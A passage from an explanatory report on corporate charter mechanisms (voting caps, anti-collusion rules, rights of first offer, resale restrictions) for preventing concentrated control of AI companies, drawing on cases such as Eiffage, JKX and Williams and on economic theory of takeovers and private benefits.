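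Together, the limits deal with most forms of vote buying. An investor that paid other shareholders to vote its way would have an arrangement with them about voting, so their shares would count towards its 10%. If it paid them to abstain, the recalculated limit would apply. Neither rule depends on whether money changed hands, so once the company finds out about a deal, it can enforce its cap without first asking a court to decide whether buying the votes was lawful.

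Like section 203, the charter makes an exception for open campaigns, so the limit does not apply to anyone who asks for revocable proxies under the full federal rules. It does apply to private requests to ten or fewer holders, which those rules treat more lightly. The company's own requests for proxies are also exempt, so its managers can collect as many as shareholders will give them, an advantage that worried some legislatures in the nineteenth century.

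The clause may also interfere with shareholders' right to call a special meeting. Holders of 20% of the stock can demand one, but the charter counts only shares that could be voted under the cap. Under a literal reading, a group with 25% that had already agreed how to vote at the meeting would have only ten of the 85 votes that counted, or less than 12%. To reach the 20% threshold, its members would have to agree to call the meeting without agreeing how to vote at it.

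Shareholders who collude can lose money as well as votes. The company has a separate 20% ceiling on ownership, which also combines the holdings of related persons, and it must buy any excess at the stock's par value of one cent a share. Two funds with 12.5% each would breach the ceiling if they came to an understanding. To bring them down to 20% of the remaining stock, the company would have to buy shares equal to 6.25% of the original total for almost nothing. That risk should discourage secret pacts, but it could also keep cautious investors from talking to one another at all.

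The board decides who is acting together. It can demand full information from anyone it reasonably believes to be over a limit, or to own 5% or more without having reported it. If the board decides in good faith, on the information reasonably available, its decision is "conclusive and binding". The same words in CCSB's charter did not protect its directors, so a shareholder could probably still challenge a biased decision in court, but not an honest mistake.

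The board cannot favour a friendly holder by exempting it from the 10% limit unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves. But the charter does not require SEC approval before the board disregards an opponent's votes.

Intercontinental Exchange's limits protect the supervision of stock exchanges and lapse if the company no longer controls one. In the notice of its May 2026 annual meeting, the company asked shareholders to approve additions to the limits for regulatory compliance (Intercontinental Exchange, 2026). An AI company could copy the wording, but it would currently have no equivalent regulator to approve the exemptions.

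### Eiffage and the 89 shareholders

The people running a shareholders' meeting at Eiffage, a French construction group, decided on the day of the meeting whether shareholders had colluded. Sacyr, a Spanish rival, had become Eiffage's largest shareholder and raised its stake to 33.32%, just under the one-third that would have forced it to make a takeover offer. Eiffage repeatedly refused Sacyr board seats. Meanwhile, several Spanish companies bought Eiffage stock, according to Hogan Lovells (2008), and on 13 April 2007 the French market regulator, the AMF, opened an inquiry into the trading.

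Eiffage held its annual meeting five days later. The bureau, the panel of officers that runs a French shareholders' meeting, cancelled the votes of 89 Spanish shareholders. It said they were acting in concert with Sacyr and had not declared that the group had crossed a reporting threshold. IPE Real Assets' *Eiffage cancels voting right of 89 Spanish shareholders* describes them as small holders and reports that Sacyr's president walked out with many others. KHL reports that Sacyr lost its votes too, but Hogan Lovells mentions only the 89. Sacyr did not get a board seat.

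The next day Sacyr announced a bid for all of Eiffage, offering shares in exchange. The AMF rejected the bid on 26 June. It had found that Sacyr was acting in concert with at least six other shareholders (European Commission, 2008), and it demanded a new offer with a cash option at the highest price the group had paid. KHL's *Sacyr to appeal against AMF Eiffage ruling* (2008) reported that Sacyr would challenge the decision. The appeal suspended the AMF's order to make a new offer.

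Sacyr gave up the following spring. On 17 April 2008 it sold its whole stake, with Eiffage's agreement, to French institutional investors for €1.92 billion, according to Expatica's *Sacyr sells stake in Eiffage for EUR 1.92b* (2008).

The AMF's finding supports the suspicion that Sacyr had allies, but it does not show that the bureau was right about all 89 holders. The bureau had acted against them within days of the inquiry's opening. The AMF took more than two months to establish that Sacyr had acted in concert with at least six holders, and by then the meeting was over. A later decision in favour of some of the 89 could have restored their rights for the future, but Sacyr would already have gone months without the board seats it wanted.

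The case also changed how the AMF approaches secret alliances. Revue Banque dates a new reading of concert, and of the proof it requires, to the 2007 decision. Regulators have reason to accept less direct proof, since careful allies don't sign contracts. A company that adopts a regulator's standard of proof lacks the regulator's powers of investigation and its independence from the contest.

### The directors' motives at JKX

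In 2013 the board of the British oil and gas company JKX had better grounds for suspicion than CCSB's directors did, but it still lost. Two shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, together held 39% of the company, according to Locke Lord (2015), the law firm that represented Glengary. That was enough to outvote everyone else at any meeting where less than 78% of the shares were voted. The directors believed the two were mounting a "corporate raid".

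British law lets a company ask who has an interest in its shares. *Eclairs Group Ltd (Appellant) v JKX Oil & Gas plc (Respondent)* (2015), the UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment, describes how JKX used this power. In March and May 2013, JKX asked both holders, and the businessmen behind them, about their shares and any agreements between them. They admitted having interests in the shares but denied any agreement. On 23 May, Eclairs publicly urged shareholders to vote against the board's resolutions, including the re-election of some directors, at the annual meeting on 5 June.

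A week after Eclairs' appeal, the board met and decided the answers were false. JKX's constitution allowed the board to restrict shares if it had reasonable cause to believe an answer was materially incorrect. The board suspended both holders' votes and limited their right to transfer their shares.

The trial judge, Mann, agreed that the directors had reasonable cause to believe there was an agreement. But directors may use a power only for the purpose for which it was given, and he found that they had used this one to influence the vote. A majority of the Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that the shareholders could have avoided the restrictions by answering more fully and that the proper-purpose rule did not suit a battle for control.

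The Supreme Court restored Mann's decision. JKX's constitution did not state what the power was for, so Lord Sumption inferred its purpose from the wording and the business context. He found three purposes: to press shareholders to answer, to protect the company from making decisions without the information, and to punish a failure to supply it. Helping one side win a vote was not among them. Four of the six directors had thought only about the effect on the meeting. The court thought the proper purpose rule probably matters most in a battle for control.

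Directors often have mixed motives. Lord Sumption, with Lord Hodge's support, would have asked whether the board would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. The other three judges left that question open, so the case does not settle how an English court should treat a board that acts both to learn the truth and to secure its own re-election.

An AI company could avoid the gap in JKX's constitution by stating the purpose of its clause. If the charter says that the company may suspend votes to prevent undisclosed joint control, influencing the result of a meeting becomes part of the clause's legitimate purpose. That would strengthen the company's position in a court that reasons as Sumption did, but it would probably not protect directors who enforced the clause only against their opponents. It is safer to give the decision to suspend votes to someone whose job does not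 depend on the result, and to send requests for information on a fixed date every year, before anyone knows who will oppose the board.

### When talking counts as concert at Williams

Williams, an American pipeline company, wrote a definition so broad that it covered conversations. Its share price fell about 55% between January and 19 March 2020, as the pandemic and an oil price war hit energy companies. That day the board adopted a one-year poison pill to keep activists, investors who press companies for changes, from using the low price to gain influence. The board knew of no specific activist with such a plan.

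The pill had a 5% threshold, which few companies had ever used, and it added together the shares of anyone acting in concert. Under its definition, two investors were in concert if they knowingly acted together, in parallel or towards a common goal in a matter related to changing or influencing control. Each had to know what the other was doing and take it into account. The board also needed another sign that they meant to cooperate, such as exchanging information, attending meetings or holding discussions.

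A "daisy chain" clause extended the group further. If fund A acted in concert with fund B, and fund B did so separately with fund C, then A and C also counted as acting in concert, even if neither had heard of the other. If each held 2%, their combined stake would have exceeded the threshold. These provisions did not apply to the company's directors and officers when they acted in those roles.

Shareholders sued, and McCormick, who would later decide the CCSB case, struck the pill down. Because Delaware boards can use pills to protect themselves, a court asks whether the directors had reasonable grounds to see a threat and whether their response was proportionate. Two of the threats Williams named, activism in general and the short-term thinking it might bring, were hypothetical and did not qualify as threats under this test. The third was that an investor might secretly build a large stake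 before having to report it. Federal rules at the time gave investors ten days to report after passing 5%, and in 2010 two activist groups had bought more than a quarter of the retailer J.C. Penney within that window. McCormick assumed that preventing such a surprise was a legitimate aim, but found the pill far out of proportion to the threat.

McCormick considered the definition of concert a worse problem than the 5% threshold. To show why, she adapted an example from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock. Two investors each own 3% of Williams. One writes to the company asking for new environmental and social policies, and threatens to challenge the board for its seats if it refuses. The other reads about the letter and agrees with it. McCormick thought the second investor probably couldn't discuss the idea with the first, with other shareholders or even with the board without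 risking triggering the pill.

Williams replied that its pill still allowed public campaigns for proxies. But shareholders usually ask one another privately for their views before starting a campaign, because a failed one costs money and damages their reputation, and the exemption did not cover those early talks. The company also argued that its board would never punish routine conversations. McCormick answered that shareholders have to act on what a board could do. One witness explained that the board could silence an activist without triggering the pill, by telephoning, pointing to the definition and suggesting that the activist stay quiet.

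Most of the directors admitted they had not read the pill's main terms before the lawsuit. Two board meetings, of 75 and 40 minutes, had dealt almost entirely with the 5% threshold. The definition, which mattered most in court, had come from lawyers' drafts.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in November 2021. In *Delaware Justices Affirm BLB&G's Post-Trial Win in Williams* (2021), the shareholders' lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, hope that the ruling will make boards slower to target activists. Jones Day, in *Delaware Chancery Court Strikes 5% Poison Pill With "Extreme" Features* (2021), also sees the definition of acting in concert as the fatal flaw, but does not read the case as a radical break with earlier decisions, which mostly supported pills. McCormick did not rule out milder pills. She discussed one that would exempt investors who disclosed their stake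 within two days of passing 5%, and another that would keep a low threshold but add investors' shares together only if they had an express agreement.

Courts would probably review a charter clause less strictly than the Williams pill, because investors accept the charter when they buy their shares, whereas directors adopt a pill without asking them. But the clause would discourage shareholders from talking to each other in much the same way. Shareholders at an AI company may need to discuss a safety failure or an unreliable chief executive before any of them is ready to act. If the charter treats those talks as collusion, a rule against joint control will mainly protect the managers. A better clause would void votes only if shareholders had agreed how to cast them, and would expressly permit shareholders to exchange views.

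### Searching the ownership records

If a clause voids votes only when shareholders have an agreement, the company has to find that agreement. A computer can help when two holders are linked through companies they own. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) describes such a search on behalf of the Italian government, which can veto foreign takeovers of strategic companies. The database covers unlisted Italian companies and the people and companies that own them, with almost seven million entries and more than six million ownership links.

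The search treats an investor as controlling a company if the investor and the companies it already controls together own more than half of it. The program adds each newly controlled company's shareholdings to the investor's total and repeats the search until it finds no more controlled companies. In one of the paper's examples, a foreign company wants to buy 51% of company A and 90% of company C. A owns 20% of a strategic company and C owns 31%. The foreign company would then control A and C, and through them 51% of the strategic company, without directly buying any of the strategic company's shares.

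Suppose that one foreign company buys A and an unrelated one buys C. Neither controls the strategic company, so the ordinary search flags neither of them. Bellomarini and colleagues therefore give the program a list of suspects and have it treat each one as if it controlled the others. The program then adds the two stakes and again reports 51%.

This calculation shows what the suspects could do if they were colluding, but it isn't evidence that they are, because the program assumes collusion from the start. The result also depends on who is on the list. If Quarry listed all 48 of its shareholders, the calculation would show that the group controls the company, whether or not any of them were colluding.

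Shareholding records don't show a secret agreement between parties who own no part of each other. At CCSB, Johnson was a longtime friend of the buyer of his shares, a connection that no register of shareholdings would show. A search for friendships would have found the link but wrongly suggested collusion.

When ownership records are incomplete, Bellomarini and colleagues suggest a cautious search that assigns every share with an unknown owner to the suspect. That may suit a government deciding whether to examine a takeover, but it would be a harsh basis for cancelling votes at a listed company, where brokers, nominees and derivatives hide many of the real owners.

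The search is more useful for deciding which relationships to investigate. With one vote per share and full turnout, Quarry's founder and supplier would need six small holders to reach a majority. The founder and the state fund would need 11, and the supplier and the fund would need 26 if the founder opposed them. Quarry should therefore investigate any link between the founder and the supplier most closely, and can largely ignore two small holders who share an address.

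### Why most alarms may be false

If collusion is rare, even an accurate test for it will mostly flag innocent shareholders. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 blocs of shareholders that vote alike, and 20 of them are colluding. Its test catches 90% of the colluding blocs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 18 of the 20 colluding blocs and 49 of the 980 innocent ones, so only 27% of the flagged blocs are colluding.

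The result depends heavily on how common collusion is and how often the test accuses the innocent:

| Colluding blocs in 1,000 | Test | Blocs flagged | Flagged blocs that are colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 20 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | About 28 | 65% |
| 200 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 220 | 82% |
| 20 | Two independent tests, each as in the first row | About 19 | 87% |

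These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of collusion among shareholders. They still show why the same evidence can deserve different weight in different settings. Collusion may be more common among large holders in a fight for control than among all investors who happen to vote alike, so a flag during a contest could be more reliable. But directors also have the strongest motive during a contest to see collusion that isn't there.

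A second test makes it much more likely that a flagged bloc really colluded, provided that the test uses different evidence. If the first test looks at voting records, the second might look at messages, payments or the timing of share purchases. Running another program on the same voting records would add little, because two funds that voted alike for innocent reasons would probably fail both tests. Requiring a bloc to fail both tests also means catching fewer of the 20 colluding blocs, about 16 instead of 18.

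The penalty should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. A pattern in the votes can justify a request for information, which an innocent fund can answer with little more than a letter. The company should have to prove an actual agreement before any votes are cancelled. An arbitrator accepted by both sides, or a court, could decide after hearing from the accused holders.

There will often be too little time for a proper hearing. The company could then count the ballots twice, with and without the disputed votes. If both counts give the same winner, the company can deal with the accusation later. If they differ, as they did at CCSB, the charter needs to specify which directors run the company until a court rules, and it should limit what they may do in the meantime. The Delaware courts did not resolve the CCSB election dispute until 2023, and an AI company could sell its data centres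 or release a new model in far less time.

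## Rights of first offer on share transfers

A right of first offer applies when shares change hands, before a new owner can vote them. The company only has to check that the seller made the required offer and that the buyers were eligible; it doesn't have to prove that shareholders have a secret agreement. The right lets existing holders keep out a newcomer who is gathering shares. But it doesn't shrink a stake that is already large, and without an ownership cap it can help large holders buy more.

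### A sale step by step

Suppose Quarry AI is worth $1 trillion, so each of its 100 shares is worth $10 billion. The founder, who has 30 shares, wants to sell five. Quarry has a 15% ownership ceiling that exempts the founder's existing stake. Its charter could require these steps, with time limits that are only examples:

1. The founder sends Quarry a notice with the number of shares, the price and any other terms. Here the offer is five shares for $50 billion.
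2. Quarry passes the offer to every other holder below the ceiling, and they have 30 days to accept.
3. The holders who accept divide the shares in proportion to what they already own.
4. If some holders decline, the others have ten more days to take the shares left over.
5. The founder then has 90 days to sell the remainder to outsiders for at least $10 billion a share. To accept less, or to sell later, the founder must make the existing holders a new offer.

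The cloud supplier already owns 15% and cannot buy more. The state fund's ten shares and the small holders' 45 add up to 55, so the fund may buy 10/55 of the founder's five shares, or about 0.91% of the company. Each small holder may buy 1/55 of those five shares, or about 0.09% of the company.

Partial acceptance can cause a sale to fail. If the existing holders take three of the five shares, an outsider who wanted a 5% stake can buy only 2% and may walk away. The charter could let the founder withdraw the offer unless the holders take all five, but then small holders can buy only if a richer holder takes the rest.

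A seller can also evade the right by quoting an inflated price. The founder might ask $70 billion, wait for everyone to decline, and sell to a friendly outsider who officially pays $70 billion but gets $20 billion back through a separate contract. Or the founder might hold the shares through a company and sell that company, which leaves Quarry's share register unchanged. The charter should require the seller to disclose every related payment, and should treat the sale of a company that holds Quarry shares as a sale of the shares.

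### Who can afford to accept

At this valuation, each small holder would have 30 days to raise $909 million for its portion. The fund would need $9.1 billion. If the small holders cannot pay, their portions pass under step 4 to whoever can.

The table shows the percentages that would result from the founder's sale:

| Who buys the five shares | Founder | Cloud supplier | State fund | Everyone else |
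|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% ceiling, all eligible holders buy | 25 | 15 | 10.9 | 49.1 |
| 15% ceiling, small holders cannot pay | 25 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| No ceiling, all holders buy | 25 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 48.2 |
| No ceiling, small holders cannot pay | 25 | 18 | 12 | 45 |
| No right of first offer, five new outsiders buy | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |

The sale to outsiders disperses ownership the most. Even with the ceiling, the three largest holders' combined stake stays at 55% when the small holders cannot pay for the shares.

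The ceiling matters more in a bigger sale. If the founder sold all 30 shares and only the supplier and the fund could pay, then without a ceiling they would end up with 33% and 22% and together control the company. With the ceiling, the fund could buy five shares and the supplier none, and the other 25 would go to outsiders.

Without a ceiling, the founder could also use the right to bid for shares before any outsider whenever a small holder wanted to sell. If nobody else could afford the shares, 21 such purchases would take the founder from 30% to 51%. They would cost $210 billion at a $1 trillion valuation, but only $210 million if Quarry were a start-up worth $1 billion.

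New shares raise the same problem. In a rights offer, a company invites every holder to buy new stock in proportion to its stake. Ofer (2023) argues in *Control Expropriation Via Rights Offers* that this does not always put shareholders on an equal footing, although investors often regard it as fair. If Quarry had no ceiling and offered 100 new shares, and the founder bought a full allotment while nobody else bought any, the founder would have 60 of 130 shares, or 46%.

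A charter could counter this by offering shares to the smallest holders first, or by dividing them equally among holders. Equal division would give each of the 46 eligible holders 0.11% of Quarry, slightly more than a small holder gets under the proportional rule, but it would not help holders who can't afford the shares. The charter should also bar small holders from transferring their allotments, since an investor could otherwise pay 45 of them to buy on its behalf.

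### First offer and first refusal

Under a right of first refusal, the founder would agree a price with an outside buyer, then offer the existing holders the shares on the same terms. This version is more common in shareholder agreements, according to *The pitfalls of pre-emptive rights* (2023), a guide by the law firm Allens.

The outsider bears much of the risk. It might spend months studying Quarry, only for the state fund to take the shares at the price the outsider worked out. If the existing holders decline the shares, the outsider may have overpaid. Suppose the founder's five shares are worth either $40 billion or $60 billion, with equal probability, and the existing holders know which. An outsider who bids the average, $50 billion, loses the shares to an existing holder when they are worth $60 billion and gets them only when they are worth $40 billion. A careful outsider therefore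 bids no more than $40 billion.

The winner's curse is the tendency of a winning bidder to overpay. Bikhchandani, Lippman and Ryan, in *On the Right-of-First-Refusal*, show that a right of first refusal makes it worse for outsiders when the buyers' valuations are related. In that case, the right's holder often gains less than the seller loses.

A right of first refusal can hurt the seller even if every bidder knows exactly what the shares are worth to them. Grosskopf and Roth (2009), in *If you are offered the Right of First Refusal, should you accept?*, show this for an auction in which the price rises until one bidder is left. Suppose three bidders value the founder's stake at $60 billion, $50 billion and $40 billion. Normally the $60 billion bidder wins and pays about $50 billion. If the $50 billion bidder has a right of first refusal, it can stay out of the auction, let the bidding stop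 at $40 billion and claim the stake at that price. It gains $10 billion, the founder receives $10 billion less, and the shares don't go to the bidder who values them most.

Under a right of first offer, the founder's first price becomes the minimum for outsiders, so an ambitious price might leave the founder with no sale. *First-Purchase Rights* (Kahan, Leshem and Sundaram, 2012) models a seller who bargains with several buyers in turn. In the model, a right of first offer leads the seller to ask less at the start, which tends to increase the combined gain of the seller and the right's holder. But the seller may later have to make offers to outsiders that it would not otherwise choose. A right of first refusal shifts value from outside buyers to the holder, and can also distort the seller's offers. The seller and the holder would both want to agree to one of these rights in advance under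 some conditions, which differ for the two rights.

Under a right of first offer, outsiders can bid without fear that an existing holder will take the shares at the last moment, but they still have reason to be suspicious. If well-informed holders declined the shares at $10 billion each, they may know something bad about Quarry, and the founder cannot reassure an outsider by cutting the price. Their refusal is less worrying because the ownership ceiling barred the supplier from buying and the small holders may have lacked the money.

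Rights of first offer and rights of first refusal both make it harder for an owner to market what it wants to sell, as Katten's *Differentiating Between ROFOs and ROFRs* notes. In business partnerships, that may be the purpose. Walker's *Rethinking Rights of First Refusal* (1999) argues that a right of first refusal is an expensive way to prevent a breakdown in bargaining, and that partners must want it to discourage one another from leaving. Discouraging exit is a drawback for a company that wants to disperse control. At Quarry, it may keep the founder at 30% when the founder would have been happy to sell down to 15%.

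### A right that can hurt its holder

Allens warns that either right often works in practice as a last right, usually because the drafters thought too little about how a sale would run. A common hybrid lets the holder respond both before and after outsiders do. The television network NBC had this kind of right in 2001, when its contract with Paramount for the series *Frasier* expired. After a month of exclusive talks, Paramount would make a last offer. If NBC refused it, Paramount could license the show elsewhere at that price or higher, but NBC had ten days to match any deal at a lower price.

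British law gives many tenants a similar right when their landlord sells the building. If the tenants decline, the landlord generally has 12 months to sell to anyone else, but must offer it to them again before accepting a lower price. Step 5 at Quarry works nearly the same way.

Grosskopf and Roth found that such a right can hurt its holders. In their model, a seller and a buyer divide 25 tokens, and the seller approaches the holder before approaching an outsider. The buyers can hold out if the seller can keep improving a rejected offer. In a slightly adjusted version of the game without the right, the first buyer should in theory get 23 tokens and the seller two.

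Adding the right reverses this prediction, and the seller gets 24 tokens. The outsider knows that the holder will match any price below the one the holder refused, so the outsider gains nothing by bargaining for less and accepts the refused price. The seller can now ask the holder for a high price, because an outsider will pay it if the holder doesn't.

Grosskopf and Roth tested the theory on 180 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who played 20 rounds for tokens worth five cents each. The right made no significant difference in the first round. By the last round, first buyers averaged 4.4 tokens with the right and 8.67 without it, while sellers averaged 19.33 with it and 15.67 without it. Of the final offers to outsiders, 69% equalled the offer the holder had refused, and the outsiders accepted all of these. When an outsider accepted a better deal, the holder always took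 the deal instead.

In another version, sellers could make each buyer only one offer. Theory predicts that the seller then gets almost everything with or without the right of first offer, and in the experiment the right had no significant effect on its holder.

The players knew exactly how much money they were dividing, and only one of them had the right. Quarry's 47 other holders would be less sure of the value of its shares, and some might pay extra for the votes. Still, the result is a reason for drafters to be careful with step 5. By using the small holders' right, a founder could hold out for a high price from outsiders and then demand that price from the small holders too. The right isn't necessarily bad overall, because in the model it also leads the seller to choose whichever buyer values the asset more.

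### Binding later buyers in Delaware

Section 202 of the Delaware Code, which also governs ownership ceilings, expressly permits a requirement that shareholders offer their shares to others before selling them elsewhere. The recipients of the offer must be able to accept "within a reasonable time", which the section does not define. The seller may have to offer the shares to the company, other holders or "any other person", so a charter could give the first chance to an employee trust or a charity instead of the richest shareholders.

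A seller may ignore the duty to offer shares first and sell to a buyer who doesn't know about it. As with an ownership ceiling, the restriction binds that buyer if it is shown conspicuously on the share certificate. If the shares have no certificates, the Delaware Code requires the company to send the registered owner a notice of the restriction within a reasonable time after the shares are issued or transferred. The notice may arrive after the buyer has paid, so it is safer to have every buyer sign an acknowledgement of the restriction before paying.

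Phixios, a small Delaware company, lost a case because it had not properly notified a shareholder of a restriction on his stock. Its shareholder agreement let a majority of shareholders revoke the stock of anyone who harmed the company, in return for the stock's par value. In March 2015 Phixios gave an employee, Jon Henry, 50,000 shares and a certificate that did not mention the agreement. The company emailed him the agreement in August, and he replied with thanks but did not open it. Phixios later accused him of competing with it and revoked his shares.

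Montgomery-Reeves (2017), in *Jon Henry v. Phixios Holdings, Inc*, ruled that Henry was still a shareholder. A restriction not shown on the stock certificate binds only a holder who actually knew about it before acquiring the stock or who agreed to it afterwards. Learning about it later or acknowledging an email is not enough. Phixios said it had explained the agreement to Henry before issuing his shares, but the judge did not believe its witness, and the company could not produce the email it claimed to have sent him.

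A buyer cannot escape a transfer restriction by avoiding the documents. Montgomery-Reeves contrasted Henry with the buyer in *Agranoff v. Miller*, a 1999 Delaware case. That buyer deliberately did not obtain a copy of an agreement until he had bought some of the stock. His agents already had a copy, and the court held that he knew about the restriction.

### Private and listed companies

A right of first offer suits a private company with a few dozen shareholders, where sales are rare and the company knows who is selling. Open Casebook describes restrictions on stock ownership as common in private companies. On an exchange, strangers trade in seconds, and a seller cannot wait 30 days for thousands of other holders to consider an offer.

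The 30-day wait in effect gives the other holders a free option at the founder's expense. If Quarry's market price rises during that time, they can buy at the old price, and if it falls, they can decline. At an annual volatility of 60%, a standard option formula values this choice at about 7% of the share price, or $3.4 billion on the founder's $50 billion stake. If the price falls, the founder must also restart the process before selling to outsiders, because the old price is still the minimum. Holders in a private company have the same option, but without a daily price they have less information about when to use it.

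A listed company could keep a narrower version of the right by contract. Its founders might agree that before privately selling any block of more than 1% of the company's stock, they will offer it to each other. This would bind the largest sellers without restricting ordinary investors or trading on the exchange, but it would tend to keep founders' shares among founders.

### Resale limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

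OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted resale by requiring the company's consent, which section 202 also permits. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) told investors that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its prior written consent. Shareholders also need consent to pledge the equity as security for a loan. OpenAI says it will "vigorously enforce" the rule, treats any transfer without consent as void, and warns that a breach may invalidate the underlying equity.

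In February 2026, while still private, Anthropic (2026) published a similar warning. Its bylaws restricted transfers of both common stock and preferred stock, the class that start-ups usually sell to investors. Any sale its board had not approved was void, and the buyer would have no shareholder rights.

A consent rule gives directors more power than a right of first offer does. Quarry's rule lets a small holder buy part of the founder's stake even if the directors dislike that holder. Under a consent rule, the directors can reject an unwelcome buyer and approve a friendly one. The notices mention no duty to offer the shares to other holders. But a consent rule also lets the company examine each buyer in advance, which would help it enforce an ownership cap.

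Both companies also warn about special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies or funds that pool many people's money to buy a single investment. Futurism's *Stonk Options* reports that more than a dozen founders and investors told Business Insider they had received many unsolicited offers for SPVs in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic barred SPVs from acquiring its stock. Wei Dai says he could have joined Anthropic's first funding round through a separate vehicle. If so, the ban was stricter than the company's early practice.

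An SPV can hide a change of ownership because the company's register shows only the SPV. If the SPV's investors sell their interests, the registered holder stays the same, and the SPV's manager normally still votes the shares. OpenAI's rule against indirect transfers covers such a sale, but OpenAI can enforce it only if it learns of the sale. Tokens, digital assets that promise a return linked to the shares, present the same difficulty, and both notices warn against them.

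The resale platforms disputed some of Anthropic's claims. In May 2026 the company updated its notice to name eight of them, including Forge and Hiive, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Forge objected to its inclusion and said it never moved private companies' shares without approval. Forge also said it was working with Anthropic to remove its name, and it added a warning about board approval to its Anthropic page. Hiive said the issuer approved every transfer Hiive handled. Sydecar described its role as administrative and said each deal's sponsors had to confirm they had the necessary consents. Unicorns Exchange called itself a matchmaking service and said its users were responsible for evaluating deals.

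By August, Anthropic's notice listed only Unicorns Exchange. It added that removing a firm from the list did not mean that Anthropic approved of the firm's investments.

Forward contracts may be the hardest of these deals to stop. The buyer pays now, and the shareholder promises to transfer the shares later, perhaps once the company has listed and the restrictions have ended. Anthropic warned that such contracts might be worthless, and its rule covered "any interest" in its stock as well as the stock itself. But the seller remains the registered holder until then and could vote as the buyer wishes. If Quarry's right of first offer applied only when shares changed hands, an outsider could use forward contracts to gather votes from dozens of small holders before any of them had to offer shares to the other shareholders.

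## Who has control when no shareholder can hold it

If a company's ownership ceiling, voting cap and anti-collusion clause all work, no shareholder can choose the board alone. The managers who already run the company are then the most likely to decide what it does. The main objection to limits on large holders is that they entrench managers, because no shareholder is strong enough to dismiss the chief executive.

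Burkart and Lee (2007) survey the economic theory of voting rights in *The One Share - One Vote Debate*. They reach no firm verdict on most departures from one vote per share, but they are more confident that ceilings on ownership and votes weaken the threat of a takeover and supervision by large shareholders, the two main checks on managers.

### The takeover threat

The threat of a takeover can discipline managers. If they run a company badly, its share price falls, and a buyer can acquire a majority, replace the managers and profit from the improvement. An ownership cap forbids the buyer from acquiring that majority. A voting cap allows the purchase but can deny the buyer control. If no shareholder may cast more than ten votes, a buyer could own 60 of Quarry AI's 100 shares and still be outvoted by the owners of the other 40.

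Even without limits, takeovers of companies with many small owners often fail. Suppose Quarry's shares are worth $10 billion each, and a buyer could raise that to $12 billion by replacing the managers. The buyer offers $11 billion a share, on condition that it gets a majority. A small holder gains more by refusing while others accept, because its share will then be worth $12 billion. If every holder reasons this way, the bid fails and all the shares stay at $10 billion. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

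A buyer that pays the full $12 billion per share makes no profit on the shares it buys in the bid, but it can profit on shares it bought earlier at the old price. If it already held 15 shares, it would gain $30 billion, enough to justify the cost of bidding. A 10% ownership cap would limit that gain to $20 billion, even if the charter allowed the bid.

Small holders can also make the opposite mistake and sell to a buyer who would harm the company. Suppose each share is worth $10 billion, and a looter offers $9 billion but would reduce the value of any share it did not buy to $7 billion. The holders would all prefer that nobody sold, but each may sell for fear that the others will. According to Burkart and Lee, voting ceilings solve this problem as long as shareholders can vote to remove them. The holders can first vote to keep the ceiling, which blocks the looter, so nobody has to sell out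 of fear. Removing a ceiling doesn't help a good buyer, however, because each holder still wants to keep its share.

Removing the threat of a takeover through an ownership cap matters less at the largest AI companies, where that threat is already weak. Few buyers could pay a trillion dollars, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX have enough votes to refuse any offer. A cap would remove a stronger threat at a smaller company with scattered shareholders, such as a data-centre owner that a larger rival could afford to buy.

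### Who would pay to supervise the managers

The holder who investigates the managers pays the whole cost, but all the holders share the benefit. Suppose Quarry is a start-up worth $1 billion, and a $2 million campaign against wasteful managers would raise its value by 1%, or $10 million. The founder owns 30% and would gain $3 million, which is more than the campaign costs. The cloud supplier would gain $1.5 million and each small holder $100,000, so none of them would pay for it alone.

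A 10% ownership ceiling would cut the founder's gain to $1 million, and nobody would have reason to act. Under a voting cap of ten votes, the founder would still gain $3 million but could cast only ten of the 75 votes, and would need 28 more to win. If supervising managers is the main concern, the voting cap is probably the better choice. It limits a holder's power to supervise but, unlike the ownership ceiling, doesn't weaken the motive, and a motivated holder can at least try to persuade others.

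This calculation depends on the company's size. If Quarry is worth $1 trillion, a 1% improvement is worth $10 billion, and a holder with 1% of the stock gains $100 million. That holder could pay for a $50 million campaign alone and still gain $50 million. The theory that small holders have no reason to act is therefore less convincing for a giant company with many holders near 1%. It still applies to someone with a few thousand dollars of stock, who would gain too little from any improvement to justify the time spent reading the accounts.

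The usual argument that protecting managers lets them plan for the long term has weak support. Burkart and Lee found little evidence that stock markets or institutional investors are short-sighted.

### What a dominant holder can take

A shareholder with enough power to dismiss bad managers can also enrich itself at the expense of the other shareholders. Economists call these gains the private benefits of control. Burkart and Lee's examples include excessive salaries and selling company assets at a low price to another firm the controlling party owns.

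The less of the company a controlling party owns, the more it gains by diverting the company's money to itself. If it owns a fraction *s* and diverts an amount *D*, it loses *sD* as a shareholder, for a net gain of (1 − *s*)*D*. Suppose Quarry's supplier arranges for Quarry to overpay by $1 billion for computing. With 15% of the stock, the supplier gains $850 million after its own loss. With 60%, it would gain $400 million. A founder who controls a company through ten-vote shares while owning just over 9% of the stock would gain about $909 million from the same scheme.

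The best argument for voting caps is that they make it harder for the supplier to force the deal through, although they leave its temptation unchanged. But by the same formula, a chief executive who owns 0.1% of Quarry and diverts $1 billion would gain $999 million, so a manager with almost no stock has the most to gain from abusing control. Caps that leave the managers in charge may replace one exploiter with another whose interests are further from the shareholders'.

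Burkart and Lee describe a similar trade-off in laws that require one vote per share. Such laws would probably reduce conflict between large and small shareholders but would tend to strengthen managers against both. Whether shareholders gain depends on what else restrains the managers, such as the courts or a strong board.

### Caps in European companies

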